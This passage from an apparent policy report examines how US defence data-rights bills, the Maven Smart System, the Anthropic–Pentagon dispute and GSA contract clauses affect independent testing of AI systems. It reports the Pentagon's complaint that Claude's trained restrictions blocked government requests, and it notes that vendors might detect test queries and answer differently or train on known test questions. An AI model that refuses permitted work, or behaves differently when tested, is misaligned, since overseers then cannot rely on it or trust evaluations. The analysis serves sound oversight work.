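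Neither version would likely open the model behind the triage assistant. The Senate version would exclude it as a commercial product, and the House version would cover only what a contractor delivers. A developer that sells access to a model through an API doesn't deliver the weights, which stay on its own or its cloud host's computers. The House version could apply if the Pentagon bought a copy of a model to run on a classified network, but lawyers might then argue over whether a file of weights counts as software, technical data or neither.

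The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, but an attempt to bring the Senate bill to the floor failed by 50 votes to 46, according to POGO (2026), a group that campaigns for government accountability. Robertson (2026) wrote in late July, in *Defense right to repair spurs debate over contractors' IP rights*, that the final law would probably include a right to repair. The two chambers were reconciling their bills in early October. On 3 November, Jim Carroll of the Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, said in Federal News Network's *The terms that govern how companies bring innovation to government* (2026) that he expected work on the bill to begin "almost immediately".

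The defense bill's text was still open on 12 November, when Democrats were trying to remove a measure on technology cooperation with Israel (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*). The right to repair may not survive even though both committees approved it, since the 2026 provision failed at this same late stage.

### The manufacturers' case

As with open interfaces, companies object that they have less reason to invest if they must share what they create. In a September 2026 letter, *Multi Association Letter on FY27 NDAA IP Provisions*, the Aerospace Industries Association and 14 other trade groups asked Congress to remove the House and Senate sections. They warned that a company might decline Pentagon work or offer an older product to avoid losing control of technology it also sells commercially. A start-up could be especially vulnerable because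 much of its value and its ability to attract investors may depend on a single invention.

Government purpose rights would allow much more than repairs by soldiers. The Pentagon could give a company's data to a rival competing to make the same product or developing a new one for the government. The rival could not legally use the data commercially, but its engineers would have seen it, and the original company might have trouble proving misuse.

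The trade groups also think the campaign confuses repair with production. They say the government already gets service manuals, troubleshooting guides and parts lists with unlimited rights, whereas the bills would give it data for setting up new production lines. This is a strong objection to describing the bills purely as a way to let soldiers fix their equipment, but it is weaker as an account of repair, since the Marines' mast shows that soldiers may need to make a part to keep their equipment working.

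Manufacturers' best argument may be that the Pentagon can already buy the rights it needs. When it chooses a cheaper contract without them, a later law granting them by default would change the terms on which companies based their prices. The amendment mostly avoids this problem by exempting existing contracts. But companies could charge more for new contracts, and the trade groups warn that taxpayers would then pay for data the Pentagon never uses. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) instead supports section 805 and a House proposal for an ombudsman and a mediation body.

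The paperwork could be an obstacle for commercial firms. Current law presumes that companies developed commercial products with private money, and it does not require them to keep the funding records that the House version would require. If a software company paid for a product over ten years from several sources of income and did not record who funded each component, it could lose control of its own work for lack of evidence.

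Another argument for restricting repair data is safety. A bad repair can cause a crash, and responsibility is harder to establish if a military technician has worked on the aircraft using another company's parts. These risks are a reason to train and certify repairers and to test replacement parts. They justify restricting the data only if the military cannot do those things competently.

A separate Senate proposal, section 5811, would let the government ask a court to order delivery of disputed data before the contractor has appealed. The trade groups object that this could force a prime contractor to hand over a subcontractor's secrets without permission. The triage integrator would face the same problem if a court ordered it to deliver information belonging to the model's developer.

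### The services' and reformers' case

The armed forces are mainly concerned about repairs in wartime, when a unit on a remote island may not be able to send a broken panel to a contractor or wait eight months for it to come back. Gering told Warren that government purpose rights would improve readiness, lower lifetime costs and help Marines do more of their own repairs. Civilian and military leaders from Hegseth down have supported moving control over data rights from industry to government.

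Reformers also dispute the claim that the Pentagon can simply buy more rights, because its bargaining position weakens after it chooses a weapon. Before then, it can ask several bidders to include the data in their offers. Once it has bought hundreds of vehicles and trained people to use them, only one company can sell the missing data, and that company also earns money from the repairs. Section 805 directs the Pentagon to negotiate from this weaker position. The officials who save money by leaving data out of a contract may have changed jobs by the time the repair bills arrive.

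The argument for reversing the burden of proof is that the contractor has the evidence. It knows how it paid for a component, while the government may have to reconstruct this from incomplete records. If unjustified restrictions carry little risk, a company has an incentive to mark too much of its data as private, and the amendment gives it a reason to be careful. However, "clear and convincing" is a high standard, and a lower one would still put the burden on the contractor.

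Supporters can also point out that government purpose rights do not put a design in the public domain. According to Robertson, some intellectual property scholars think the provisions would protect patents and trade secrets while strengthening national defence. The limits on commercial use help protect this intellectual property, but only if the Pentagon enforces them.

Neither side has shown how large the effects would be. In their letter, the trade groups predict that companies will stay away, but they name none that has done so over data rights. The reformers' price comparisons cover only a few parts. The Senate's approach seems easier to defend as a repair law because it leaves out commercial products, whose makers have the most to lose from sharing data. But that exclusion would also make it less useful to a military that increasingly buys commercial software.

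### Repairing a vehicle and auditing a model

An agency that cannot get its AI system audited may be in much the same position as the Marines. It may have bought the system without securing access that seemed unimportant at the time, and may now have to ask for that access from a company it cannot easily replace.

But an auditor's needs differ from those of a mechanic, who needs documents, tools and parts and usually has the broken equipment at hand. Marines could develop their own mast because they had masts to examine. The laboratory has no copy of the rented model to take apart, and even if it had full rights in every document about the triage assistant, those rights would not let the laboratory submit a test report.

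An AI audit also goes out of date faster than a repair manual, because a developer can update a model without notice. A manual for the amphibious vehicle's control panel should stay useful until the manufacturer changes the panel, which the Marines would probably notice.

The greatest difference is that the Marines can fix a panel without telling anyone outside the Corps how they did it, whereas the laboratory has to report to a parliamentary committee, and other researchers need enough detail to check its work. Government purpose rights might allow the agency to show data to a laboratory working for it, but would not clearly allow the laboratory to publish that data. US law also lets the Pentagon show restricted data to certain outside advisers who agree to keep it confidential. That would help a government that wanted private advice, but it would not help an independent auditor.

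Vendors may have less reason to oppose audits than repairs. A manufacturer loses income each time a Marine makes a repair it would have charged for, and it may lose future contracts if a rival gets its designs. A laboratory that tests a model under supervision takes no sales from the developer and need not keep any of the developer's technology. The developer could still lose business if the results were bad, but that is a poor reason for a government to let it refuse an audit.

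Auditors would probably have weaker allies, though. Generals campaign for the right to repair because it would save them money and keep their equipment working, and even with the Defense Secretary's support they failed to get it into law in 2025. An independent audit could embarrass the agency that bought the system as well as the company that sold it, so the agency may be reluctant to demand access for auditors. Pressure for such a right would have to come largely from legislators, courts or the public.

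## Closed AI systems in US military use

Much of the AI that the US military now uses combines software from several companies and runs on classified networks under contracts the public cannot read. If such a system has not been independently evaluated, the vendor's closed interface is only one possible reason. Secrecy may have kept evaluators out, the government may have had nobody to do the work, or the people in charge may not have wanted an evaluation.

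### Maven and its layers

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, Maven detects and identifies objects in imagery and video, which helps military commands direct analysts to unusual activity. Google worked on the project in its early years. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* recounts that more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the work. Google later chose not to seek follow-on contracts. Google's original contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell what rights the Pentagon had in the models Google built.

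The name Maven now refers to both a government programme and a Palantir product. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces intelligence from imagery, runs a Maven programme that buys object-detection models from vendors. The Maven Smart System, made by the data-analysis company Palantir, lets military staff see detections from such models on a map beside other intelligence and use them to plan strikes. GAO has examined NGA's programme in some detail, but its findings don't necessarily apply to Palantir's product.

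The Army awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System in May 2024, and the Pentagon raised the ceiling by $795 million a year later. Palantir owns the software, which also runs other companies' models, and the military pays to use it. In November 2024, Palantir, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business announced that they would offer Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir's platform. Press reports in March 2026 described Claude as part of the Maven Smart System.

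Different people can therefore examine different layers. The table is partly inference, because the licences are not public.

| Layer | Who controls it | What a cleared government tester could examine | What an outsider could examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagery and intelligence reports | Military and intelligence agencies | The data itself | Nothing, unless the government releases it |
| Object-detection models | Vendors, under government contracts | Detections, checked against images that people have labelled | At most, a vendor's commercial version |
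| Maven Smart System | Palantir | The outputs, and any logs and settings the licence covers | Palantir's public documentation |
| Language models such as Claude | Their developers | Answers to the tester's own prompts | The commercial version, through its API |

The system might tell a planner that a warehouse holds rockets when it holds irrigation pipes. The detection model may have mistaken the pipes for rockets, Palantir's software may have attached a report about a different building, or the language model may have misstated a correct report in its summary. A government tester could find the source of the error by comparing what each layer received with what it passed on, but only if the system keeps those records and the tester can read them. An outsider could pay for access to Claude and give it invented reports to summarise, but would learn nothing about the detection model or how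 Palantir's software matches reports to buildings.

### Replacing Claude

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over what the military could use Claude for led the Pentagon to try to replace a closed model it already relied on. The dispute was not about whether an auditor could examine the model.

The military began using Claude in connection with its operations in 2024, according to the court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth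 publicly directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts. The Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor.

Judge Gregory Katsas summarised the Pentagon's reasons for the designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a September 2026 ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed over whether their contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation already under way overseas. The Pentagon was therefore unsure whether the model would work when needed. The acting attorney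 general, Todd Blanche, argued more broadly that control over military operations belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported in April. Anthropic told the courts that the designation was a pretext for retaliating against it because it had kept its limits on autonomous warfare and surveillance.

*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Clearinghouse's summary of the case, includes the best evidence of dependence. The Pentagon banned other contractors from using Claude but required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. Anthropic called this a contradiction, and it does fit badly with the idea that Claude was too dangerous to keep, but a customer that could not immediately replace a component would also act this way. According to the March press reports, Palantir had built prompts and workflows in the Maven Smart System around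 Claude and would have to rebuild them for another model.

In May, about two months after the designation, the Pentagon reached agreements with eight other companies to use their AI technology on its classified networks. British operators, by contrast, expected to need years to replace Huawei. The Pentagon was probably more dependent than this comparison suggests, because signing an agreement is much quicker than rebuilding software and retraining its users. The agreements also create more work for evaluators. A replacement model will make different mistakes from Claude's, so evaluators can learn little about how the Maven Smart System performs with another model by testing it with Claude.

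An evaluation could have answered part of the Pentagon's question about reliability. If government testers had given Claude 1,000 requests typical of military work and it had refused none, they could have been 95% confident that it would refuse fewer than about 0.3% of similar requests. The test would have required only black-box access, though the testers would have needed realistic requests, many of them secret. The result would not have covered unusual requests or later versions of the model, and it could not have settled what the contract allowed.

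The contract with Anthropic may have added to the Pentagon's worries. Standard defence contracts oblige a contractor to keep working while a dispute is unresolved, Trope explains. But the agreements that the Pentagon signed with four leading AI companies in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million, were "other transactions" rather than standard contracts, so they probably did not have to include this obligation. Anthropic's $200 million agreement dates from the same month and was presumably one of the four. Unless the Pentagon negotiated a similar clause, it may have had less protection against a sudden withdrawal than it would have had under a standard contract.

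As with repair data, the Pentagon has more bargaining power before it depends on a product. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), Army officials described proposals to license targeting AI for the XM-30, a new combat vehicle, at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year across the fleet. The Army turned them down and is looking for cheaper licences.

The courts have split over Anthropic's case because the Pentagon relied on two separate laws. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the designation under one law was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic's speech, but accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendors. In September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other law, 2–1. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in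 mid-November.

The D.C. Circuit majority rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim on the ground that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. The Pentagon could presumably treat auditor access as an essential term too, and buy elsewhere if a vendor refused. It would not need a supply-chain designation to do that. So far its stated priority has been freedom of use. GAO reports that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications.

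### The Pentagon's own evaluators

Government testers can get the security clearances that most university researchers lack, so the military's own testing capacity matters a great deal. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the Pentagon's work on AI, and its Responsible AI Division is meant to build trust in AI systems by assessing, testing and monitoring them. GAO found that the division had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

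The Pentagon had authorised the posts in 2023, including one for an AI ethicist. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation that placed their office under the Pentagon's research and engineering chief. A council that coordinates responsible-AI work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. By April 2026, the Pentagon had not finished 29 of the 64 lines of work in its 2022 plan for responsible AI.

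Vendors did not cause any of these problems. It is less clear how many evaluations the vacancies prevented, because the division mainly sets policy and provides tools, while the armed services and defence agencies are responsible for applying them. Even with a full staff of 10 instead of three, the division would not have tested every system. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reports that the Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and that officials thought the true number was probably higher. The Pentagon agreed with GAO that it should address the division's staffing needs, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

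The Pentagon also has an office that checks whether new weapons and equipment work in realistic conditions. Its head, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, approves test plans for major programmes and reports the results to Congress. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut from 94 civilians and military personnel to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that made it harder to get systems to troops quickly, and he expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year.

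The armed services run most operational tests themselves, so a smaller office does not necessarily mean fewer tests. But it leaves fewer people to check those tests from outside the service that wants the system. The office belongs to the department that uses the systems, so it was never a fully independent auditor, but it is less likely than a programme manager to suffer from a bad result. The cuts are not evidence that anyone cancelled a test of the Maven Smart System, and the office's work covers much more than AI.

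Some evaluation capacity remains elsewhere. The Army's Project Linchpin, which provides shared infrastructure for AI, includes a contract for test and evaluation services. NGA's Maven officials told GAO that they give several vendors small contracts and test their products before making a larger purchase. This lets NGA compare models while it can still choose among suppliers. NGA has also brought computer scientists and test officials into its purchasing decisions.

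Even a willing office may struggle to find suitable people and methods. Officials at all five federal agencies in GAO's study, including the Pentagon, said they had too little access to experts such as data scientists. They also had trouble deciding how to test AI. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that no well-defined, universal tests exist because AI services are so varied and complex. More staff would help the Pentagon develop tests for its own systems, but this would take time.

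### Secrecy and the people who can still look

Even if Palantir and Anthropic both agreed to let the university laboratory test the Maven Smart System, the laboratory's staff would have to meet security requirements that the vendors have no authority to waive. They would need security clearances and an official reason to see the information. They would also have to work in an approved building, on computers connected to the classified network, and bring their testing software onto that network.

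Secrecy would also limit what the laboratory could publish. If it found that the system often missed launchers under a particular kind of camouflage, the government would have a good reason to withhold the finding, because an enemy could use it to hide launchers. But the government could also withhold an embarrassing result that would help no enemy, and outside readers would have trouble telling the difference. The laboratory might avoid some of these restrictions by testing on public imagery, but it would then learn little about how the system performs on the military's own data.

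Giving testers security clearances solves only part of the problem. For military AI, an arrangement like Huawei's centre in Banbury could give the public a short summary and a parliamentary or congressional committee the details. The public would have to trust the examiners to be honest, but the examiners could at least see the real system.

In the United States, several groups can already see secret material:

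- The Pentagon's inspector general investigates the department from within and can demand its records. The law lets the defence secretary stop an investigation that would need certain sensitive information, such as operational plans, but the secretary must tell Congress.
- GAO reviewed a classified list of more than 200 of the Pentagon's AI activities for its study of AI purchases.
- Congressional committees can hold closed hearings, demand documents and make funding conditional on a test.
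- Cleared contractors can run tests on classified networks when the government hires them.

These groups have so far published more about management than about how particular models perform, though their secret work may go further. In a redacted 2024 evaluation, the DoD Inspector General found that two documents defining the AI office's role were still drafts that June. For its 2026 studies, GAO relied on contracts, planning documents and officials' answers and did not test the AI systems itself.

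Access is not the only limitation for GAO and cleared contractors. GAO is independent of both vendor and user and publishes much of what it finds, but it would need technical staff or a hired laboratory to test the Maven Smart System. A cleared contractor may have the technical staff, but it works for the agency that uses the system, normally needs that agency's permission to publish, and may want more work from it. If GAO hired the contractor instead, the contractor would report to GAO but would still need the Pentagon to let it onto the network.

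### What stopped each evaluation

NGA officials told GAO that the Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. As a result, the officials could not hold vendors to the weekly deliveries they needed under the early contracts. They have since begun adding requirements for how well the models must perform. These requirements were missing at first because the Pentagon had put speed first and lacked experience in buying AI, not because closed interfaces prevented it from writing them.

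NGA has found intellectual property harder. Its officials spent two days with lawyers and contract staff trying to work out which rights in data and models they needed, and afterwards still wanted more training on the relevant clauses. If NGA's contracts leave out a right that a tester later needs, the technology could be closed to that tester, partly because the government lacked expertise.

GAO's October 2026 report includes more direct evidence about closed models. GAO surveyed 10 parts of the Pentagon, including the armed services and several agencies, about one use of AI each. According to Bot Mutiny, the Air Force complained that its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. In auditing terms, the Air Force lacked outside-the-box access and perhaps white-box access, though it could presumably still test the outputs. The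 published accounts do not identify the vendors or indicate whether the Air Force asked for the information and was refused.

The Marine Corps' response described a different problem: tools for responsible AI were not available in the classified environment. This is partly because of secrecy, since officials have to approve software before it can run on a classified network. But the government controls those approvals and could presumably make the tools available there with enough staff and determination, so a cooperative vendor would not have made much difference.

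Other answers suggest poor planning. EconoTimes reports that respondents for four of the 10 systems said none of their system's requirements matched the Pentagon's responsible-AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor its outputs after deployment. A closed model can make monitoring less informative, but users still receive the outputs, so a vendor's secrecy can hardly explain why an office does not know whether it plans to check them.

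Contracts can also block a test that is technically easy. In a civilian example, the Federal Emergency Management Agency bought AI for natural disaster planning through an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. Its officials told GAO that, as a result, they could not require the vendor to run tests after the purchase. The Pentagon also buys AI through existing agreements and could make the same mistake, although Pentagon guidance from October 2026 and a bill by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand now address contract terms for military AI.

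The survey's figure of one case in 10 is not a reliable estimate of how often closed models cause problems, because GAO did not choose a representative sample and asked about much more than vendors' secrecy. The survey also ran from June to August 2025, before the Pentagon signed its 2026 agreements for classified networks. If those agreements have led to wider use of commercial models, complaints like the Air Force's may have become more common.

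It is not publicly known whether anyone asked Palantir, Anthropic or the Pentagon to let an independent auditor examine the Maven Smart System, so it is also unknown which of them would have refused. Government testers may have examined the system thoroughly and kept the results secret, and if a vendor had refused them access, that would probably be secret too.

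## What US contract rules for AI say about testing and access

The Federal Emergency Management Agency could not make its AI vendor run tests after the purchase because the contract did not provide for them. The White House and the General Services Administration (GSA), which sets up government-wide purchasing contracts, are trying to set testing terms before agencies buy. A GSA clause in force since October 2026 gives government customers a right to test the language models they buy. Outsiders get no such right, so the clause's value for independent auditing depends on whether an agency can share its right with a laboratory.

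### From White House memoranda to a contract clause

The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that sets management policy for federal agencies, has issued two memoranda on buying AI. M-25-22, which covers general purchase terms, directs agencies to guard against vendor lock-in, ensure they can move their data to another supplier, and settle who has which rights in that data. M-26-04, which covers language models, requires agencies to include in their contracts truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, the two "unbiased AI principles" from an executive order by President Trump. Agencies must also get enough documentation from vendors to judge whether a model follows these principles.

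The memoranda are addressed to agencies, so a vendor has to comply only after an agency writes the requirements into a contract. The requirements also serve different purposes from an audit. Portable data helps an agency leave a vendor, and documents about ideological neutrality may reveal little about how a triage assistant treats translated reports. According to the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, M-25-22 directs agencies to let vendors do their own testing where appropriate.

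GSA's first draft of a standard clause was much broader than the one now in force. Released on 6 March in *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), it would have applied to every contract for AI capabilities. After companies objected, GSA published a narrower version in the Federal Register on 17 June as *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). GSA received more than 75 comments and revised the text again.

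GSA issued the resulting clause in late September as a class deviation, the same mechanism the Pentagon used for its new data-rights rules (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on 19 October, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. It will remain policy until GSA withdraws it or replaces it through formal rulemaking, which will include another round of public comment.

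The clause now covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature of the product and handles government data, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It would cover the triage assistant if a US agency bought it through GSA. But the testing right leaves out a good deal of military AI, such as models that only detect objects in images, like those that vendors sell to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency for Maven. The March draft would have covered these models.

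### What changed between March and June

The June draft kept the government's right to test but weakened the rules against lock-in. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the two drafts, and *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, 2026) quotes much of the June wording.

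| Subject | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Interfaces and formats | Open, standard formats and APIs for outputs, custom work and the AI system itself | Documented APIs where the service uses APIs; no proprietary formats that materially impair moving government data |
| Government testing | Automated assessments at any time, with the government's own benchmarks | The same right, still without advance notice |
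| Tools for automated tests | Contractor provides tools and interfaces for testing the system in use | Contractor still provides tools |
| Successor models | Reasonable effort to give access before a switch: 30 days for major versions, 15 for minor ones | Reasonable efforts for version changes; 30 days' notice before a planned change of model or supplier |
| Audit trail | Summaries of intermediate steps, choices between models, and sources | Still required, in a form the government can audit |
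| Documentation | Existing commercial documents on request, including decision logic and methods of testing for bias | A similar list, but no duty to disclose source code, weights or trade secrets |
| Flow-down | Contractor answers for any company that provides, operates or licenses the system | Separate clauses for developers, operators, integrators and service providers |

GSA's March wording would have barred vendors from using proprietary technologies that "create vendor dependencies". Taken literally, this might have excluded almost any closed model. The June wording protects only the government's ability to retrieve its own data and move it elsewhere. Auditors lose little from the change, because a documented interface is enough to connect test equipment. But an agency could still depend as heavily on its vendor, and have as little leverage when it asks for more access than the contract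 provides.

Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the exemption for source code, weights and trade secrets as a response to industry's concerns. The exemption probably changed little for weights, because the March draft had called only for "existing commercial documentation or disclosures", and developers of closed models do not normally give customers their weights.

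Trade secrets are a wider category. The June draft also requires contractors to document how they test for bias, and a developer could call its test methods a trade secret. If the developer of the triage assistant's model had tested it on translated text, the university laboratory would want to know which languages and how many documents the tests covered, but the exemption gives the developer a reason to refuse.

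### What the government may test

Under the March draft, the government could run its own benchmarks at any time on the system "as deployed and configured for government users". That means the assistant that agency staff use as well as the language model behind it. According to the Business Software Alliance, the June draft's definition of the system also includes prompts, retrieval tools, guardrails and interfaces.

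The contractor's duty to provide test tools matters almost as much, because it would let the laboratory submit thousands of documents automatically. The test questions would also have some protection, because both drafts treat anything submitted on the government's behalf as government data, which contractors may not use to train models. Evaluators often cannot get such a promise under ordinary commercial terms.

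The March draft, however, sets no minimum number of queries, does not mention rate limits, and leaves open whether tests count towards the usage the agency pays for. A vendor could accept tests "at any time" and still process them too slowly for a large sample. The vendor might also recognise queries sent through a special test interface and answer them differently, so the agency would need to compare some answers with those from ordinary staff accounts.

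The next table applies the March wording to four questions an auditor would ask.

| Provision | Who holds the right | Access it gives | System it covers | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated assessments | Government | Black-box | The assistant in use | Not addressed |
| Successor access | Government | Black-box, plus documentation | The next model | Not addressed |
| Audit trail | Government | Some grey-box information | The assistant in use | Not addressed, but the government owns the logs |
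| Documentation | Government, on request | Part of outside-the-box access | The model and the assistant | Confidential unless the law requires disclosure |

The audit trail gives only modest access, but it could still reveal that an overloaded provider had sent some reports to a weaker model, because it has to record which model handled a request and why. However, the system only has to summarise its intermediate steps, and a summary can leave out or misdescribe the step that caused a fault. None of the provisions gives the government the probabilities behind an answer or the model's internal activations. The laboratory could answer the question about translated reports without them, but it might need them to find faults that nobody had suspected.

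The agency largely decides whether to publish test results. The government owns the outputs, and the clause overrides conflicting commercial terms, so a vendor's standard ban on publishing benchmark results would probably not bind the agency. But the agency doesn't have to publish anything, so it could find in a test that the assistant ranks translated reports lower and tell only the contractor.

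### Sharing the right with a laboratory

Under the March draft, a laboratory hired by the agency could probably have used the testing right. The government's licence let "authorized Government personnel and contractors" use the system, and the government's benchmarks could include ones developed by others. The laboratory would be acting for the agency, so its queries would be protected as government data.

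The June draft made this less certain because it limited the licence to the purposes and scope of work in each contract or order, as Crowell explains. An agency that bought the assistant "to sort incoming documents" might face an argument over whether a university's experiments fell within that purpose. The agency could avoid this by listing evaluation by outside contractors in the scope of work before signing.

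Rules for protecting data could also hinder the laboratory. The June draft requires controls that stop staff of the contractor or any "Third-party entity" from viewing government data during normal operations. The agency could presumably show its own data to the laboratory, but the integrator would have a reason not to send the laboratory logs directly. The Coalition asked GSA to clarify whether the rule prohibited human review that the government had ordered, so contractors were evidently unsure. The safest route would be for the agency to collect the logs and pass them on, or for the contracting officer to authorise the transfer in writing.

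Even with full use of the right, the laboratory would not necessarily be independent. It would neither supply nor operate the assistant, but its freedom to report would depend on its contract with the agency. Under the March draft, benchmarks, test data and methods that the government uses also count as government data. This helps keep them from the vendor, but it could make it harder for other researchers to repeat the test unless the laboratory's contract lets it keep and publish its methods.

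A congressional committee that wanted an audit would have no right of its own under the clause. It would have to either persuade the agency to commission one or send an investigator with separate powers. However, the March draft defines the government as any entity that may obtain procurement services through GSA. Read literally, that would include the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which could then claim the right to test another agency's assistant. GSA probably did not intend this, and a vendor would surely contest it.

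### Whether integrators can bind developers

The most serious objection to the drafts was that they made contractors responsible for companies they do not control. The Coalition, whose members sell commercial products and services to the government, says that most contractors do not develop the models they use. Major developers offer standard terms, refuse to negotiate them to fit one customer's regulations, and do not write individual statements of compliance. The Business Software Alliance calls the requirements "flow ups" because the contractor has to impose them on a company with more bargaining power.

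Palantir, whose platform runs other companies' models, took the same view. It called the idea that it should answer for models it does not control "a fundamentally flawed and irrational assumption", as Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Nvidia argued that a developer that publishes an open-weight model may never see any government data or know that a contractor is using its model, so it can hardly sign a compliance statement. Microsoft was also concerned about responsibility for open and third-party models. PSC (2026), the contractors' association, also called the obligations unworkable for open-weight developers.

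The objection is convincing for some provisions but not all. The triage integrator could build a test interface without asking the developer and record its own prompts, filters and searches. The Coalition accepts that contractors can document how they configured a model and sampled its outputs. But the integrator can warn the agency of a coming model change only if the developer warns it first, and it cannot hand over internal test results that it has never seen. The laboratory could answer its question about rankings with the integrator's cooperation alone, but it would need the developer to find out why the model behaves as it does.

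The claim that developers will not negotiate also deserves some scepticism, because it describes their current commercial choices, which could change. OpenAI and Microsoft both belong to the Business Software Alliance, so some of the companies behind the comments could agree to the terms integrators say they can't get. A small integrator still can't make them agree. A developer that refuses loses one customer among many, but its refusal may cause the integrator to lose a government contract.

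The Coalition proposed two remedies. One was a safe harbour for contractors whose developers refuse to cooperate. This would be fair to the contractor, but it could leave nobody responsible, and a developer could escape the requirements by refusing. The other was for GSA to negotiate with the leading developers itself and publish a list of those that accepted its terms. That seems better for auditing, because the government has far more leverage than a small integrator and could settle test access once for every developer on the list.

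GSA compromised in the final clause by dropping the four roles and applying flow-down to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". If the triage integrator sends reports to the developer's API, the developer handles government data and the clause should apply to it. If the integrator runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the model's publisher receives no data and should have no obligations under the clause. An auditor would also need the publisher less, because the integrator would hold the weights.

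Contractors must use "best efforts" to vet their AI subcontractors, and the prime contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause. According to Wiley, the contractor can show compliance through flow-down terms, statements from subcontractors and records of its own checks. A conscientious integrator may therefore be able to satisfy GSA even if its developer withholds information the laboratory asked for.

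Flow-down may be weaker still in military purchases. Once the Pentagon publishes a list of permitted clauses, the defence act of December 2025 will bar it from imposing any others on commercial subcontractors. The Business Software Alliance argues that this limit will also apply when military buyers order through GSA. If so, a developer could have to accept the clause for a civilian agency but not for the Army. The alliance has an interest in a broad reading of the limit, and the Pentagon might answer that GSA, not the defence secretary, imposed the clause.

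### Secret tests and frequent updates

Vendors also disliked being tested by methods they could not see. Under the June draft, the government had to disclose its data and methods only when it relied on them to act against a contractor. The Business Software Alliance asked GSA to drop government-run tests and the tools for them. If GSA kept the tests, the alliance wanted advance notice, limits on frequency and protection for trade secrets, and it preferred widely accepted public benchmarks.

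Those conditions would make the tests easier for contractors and less informative for the government. A vendor can train on the questions if it knows them, and behave differently that week if it knows the date. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents smaller technology companies, acknowledges the risk that developers will build models to pass a specific test. It suggests that when contractors sign, the government give them a fixed, general description of what it will measure. This seems a sensible compromise. The triage agency, for example, could state that equally urgent reports should rank equally whatever their original language, but keep the test documents secret.

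The association's members had more reason to worry about the penalties. The June draft required models to be "neutral" and to avoid favouring "ideological dogmas", but gave no objective test for either. A contractor that failed to fix a violation could lose its contract and have to pay for removing the system, and the draft set no minimum time for the fix. The association cited the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as evidence that officials might use such powers arbitrarily. A test of ranking by language is easier to defend than a test of neutrality because both sides can count the results, but the same clause would authorise both.

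GSA addressed some of these concerns. The final clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and requires only "reasonable efforts" to make a model respond factually. It also limits a contractor's liability for removal costs to 25% of the affected order. The government may still run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses, and it can now suspend a model's use at any time.

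The June draft counted any model change that "could affect" trustworthiness, security or operational integrity as material. The Association for Competitive Technology warned that modern systems change many times a day, sometimes automatically, and that contractors could not report every adjustment. The Business Software Alliance added that a security patch may be too urgent to wait 30 days, but Pullin and colleagues note that the June draft already allowed later notice of some changes in a security emergency.

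The objection is strong for minor adjustments to a model but weaker for replacing one. Chauvin and colleagues found fewer than one suspected change per API endpoint per year, although most of the changes they found involved open-weight models. At that rate, a contractor using three models would have to send two or three notices a year. That doesn't seem excessive, since a change can make an earlier audit out of date.

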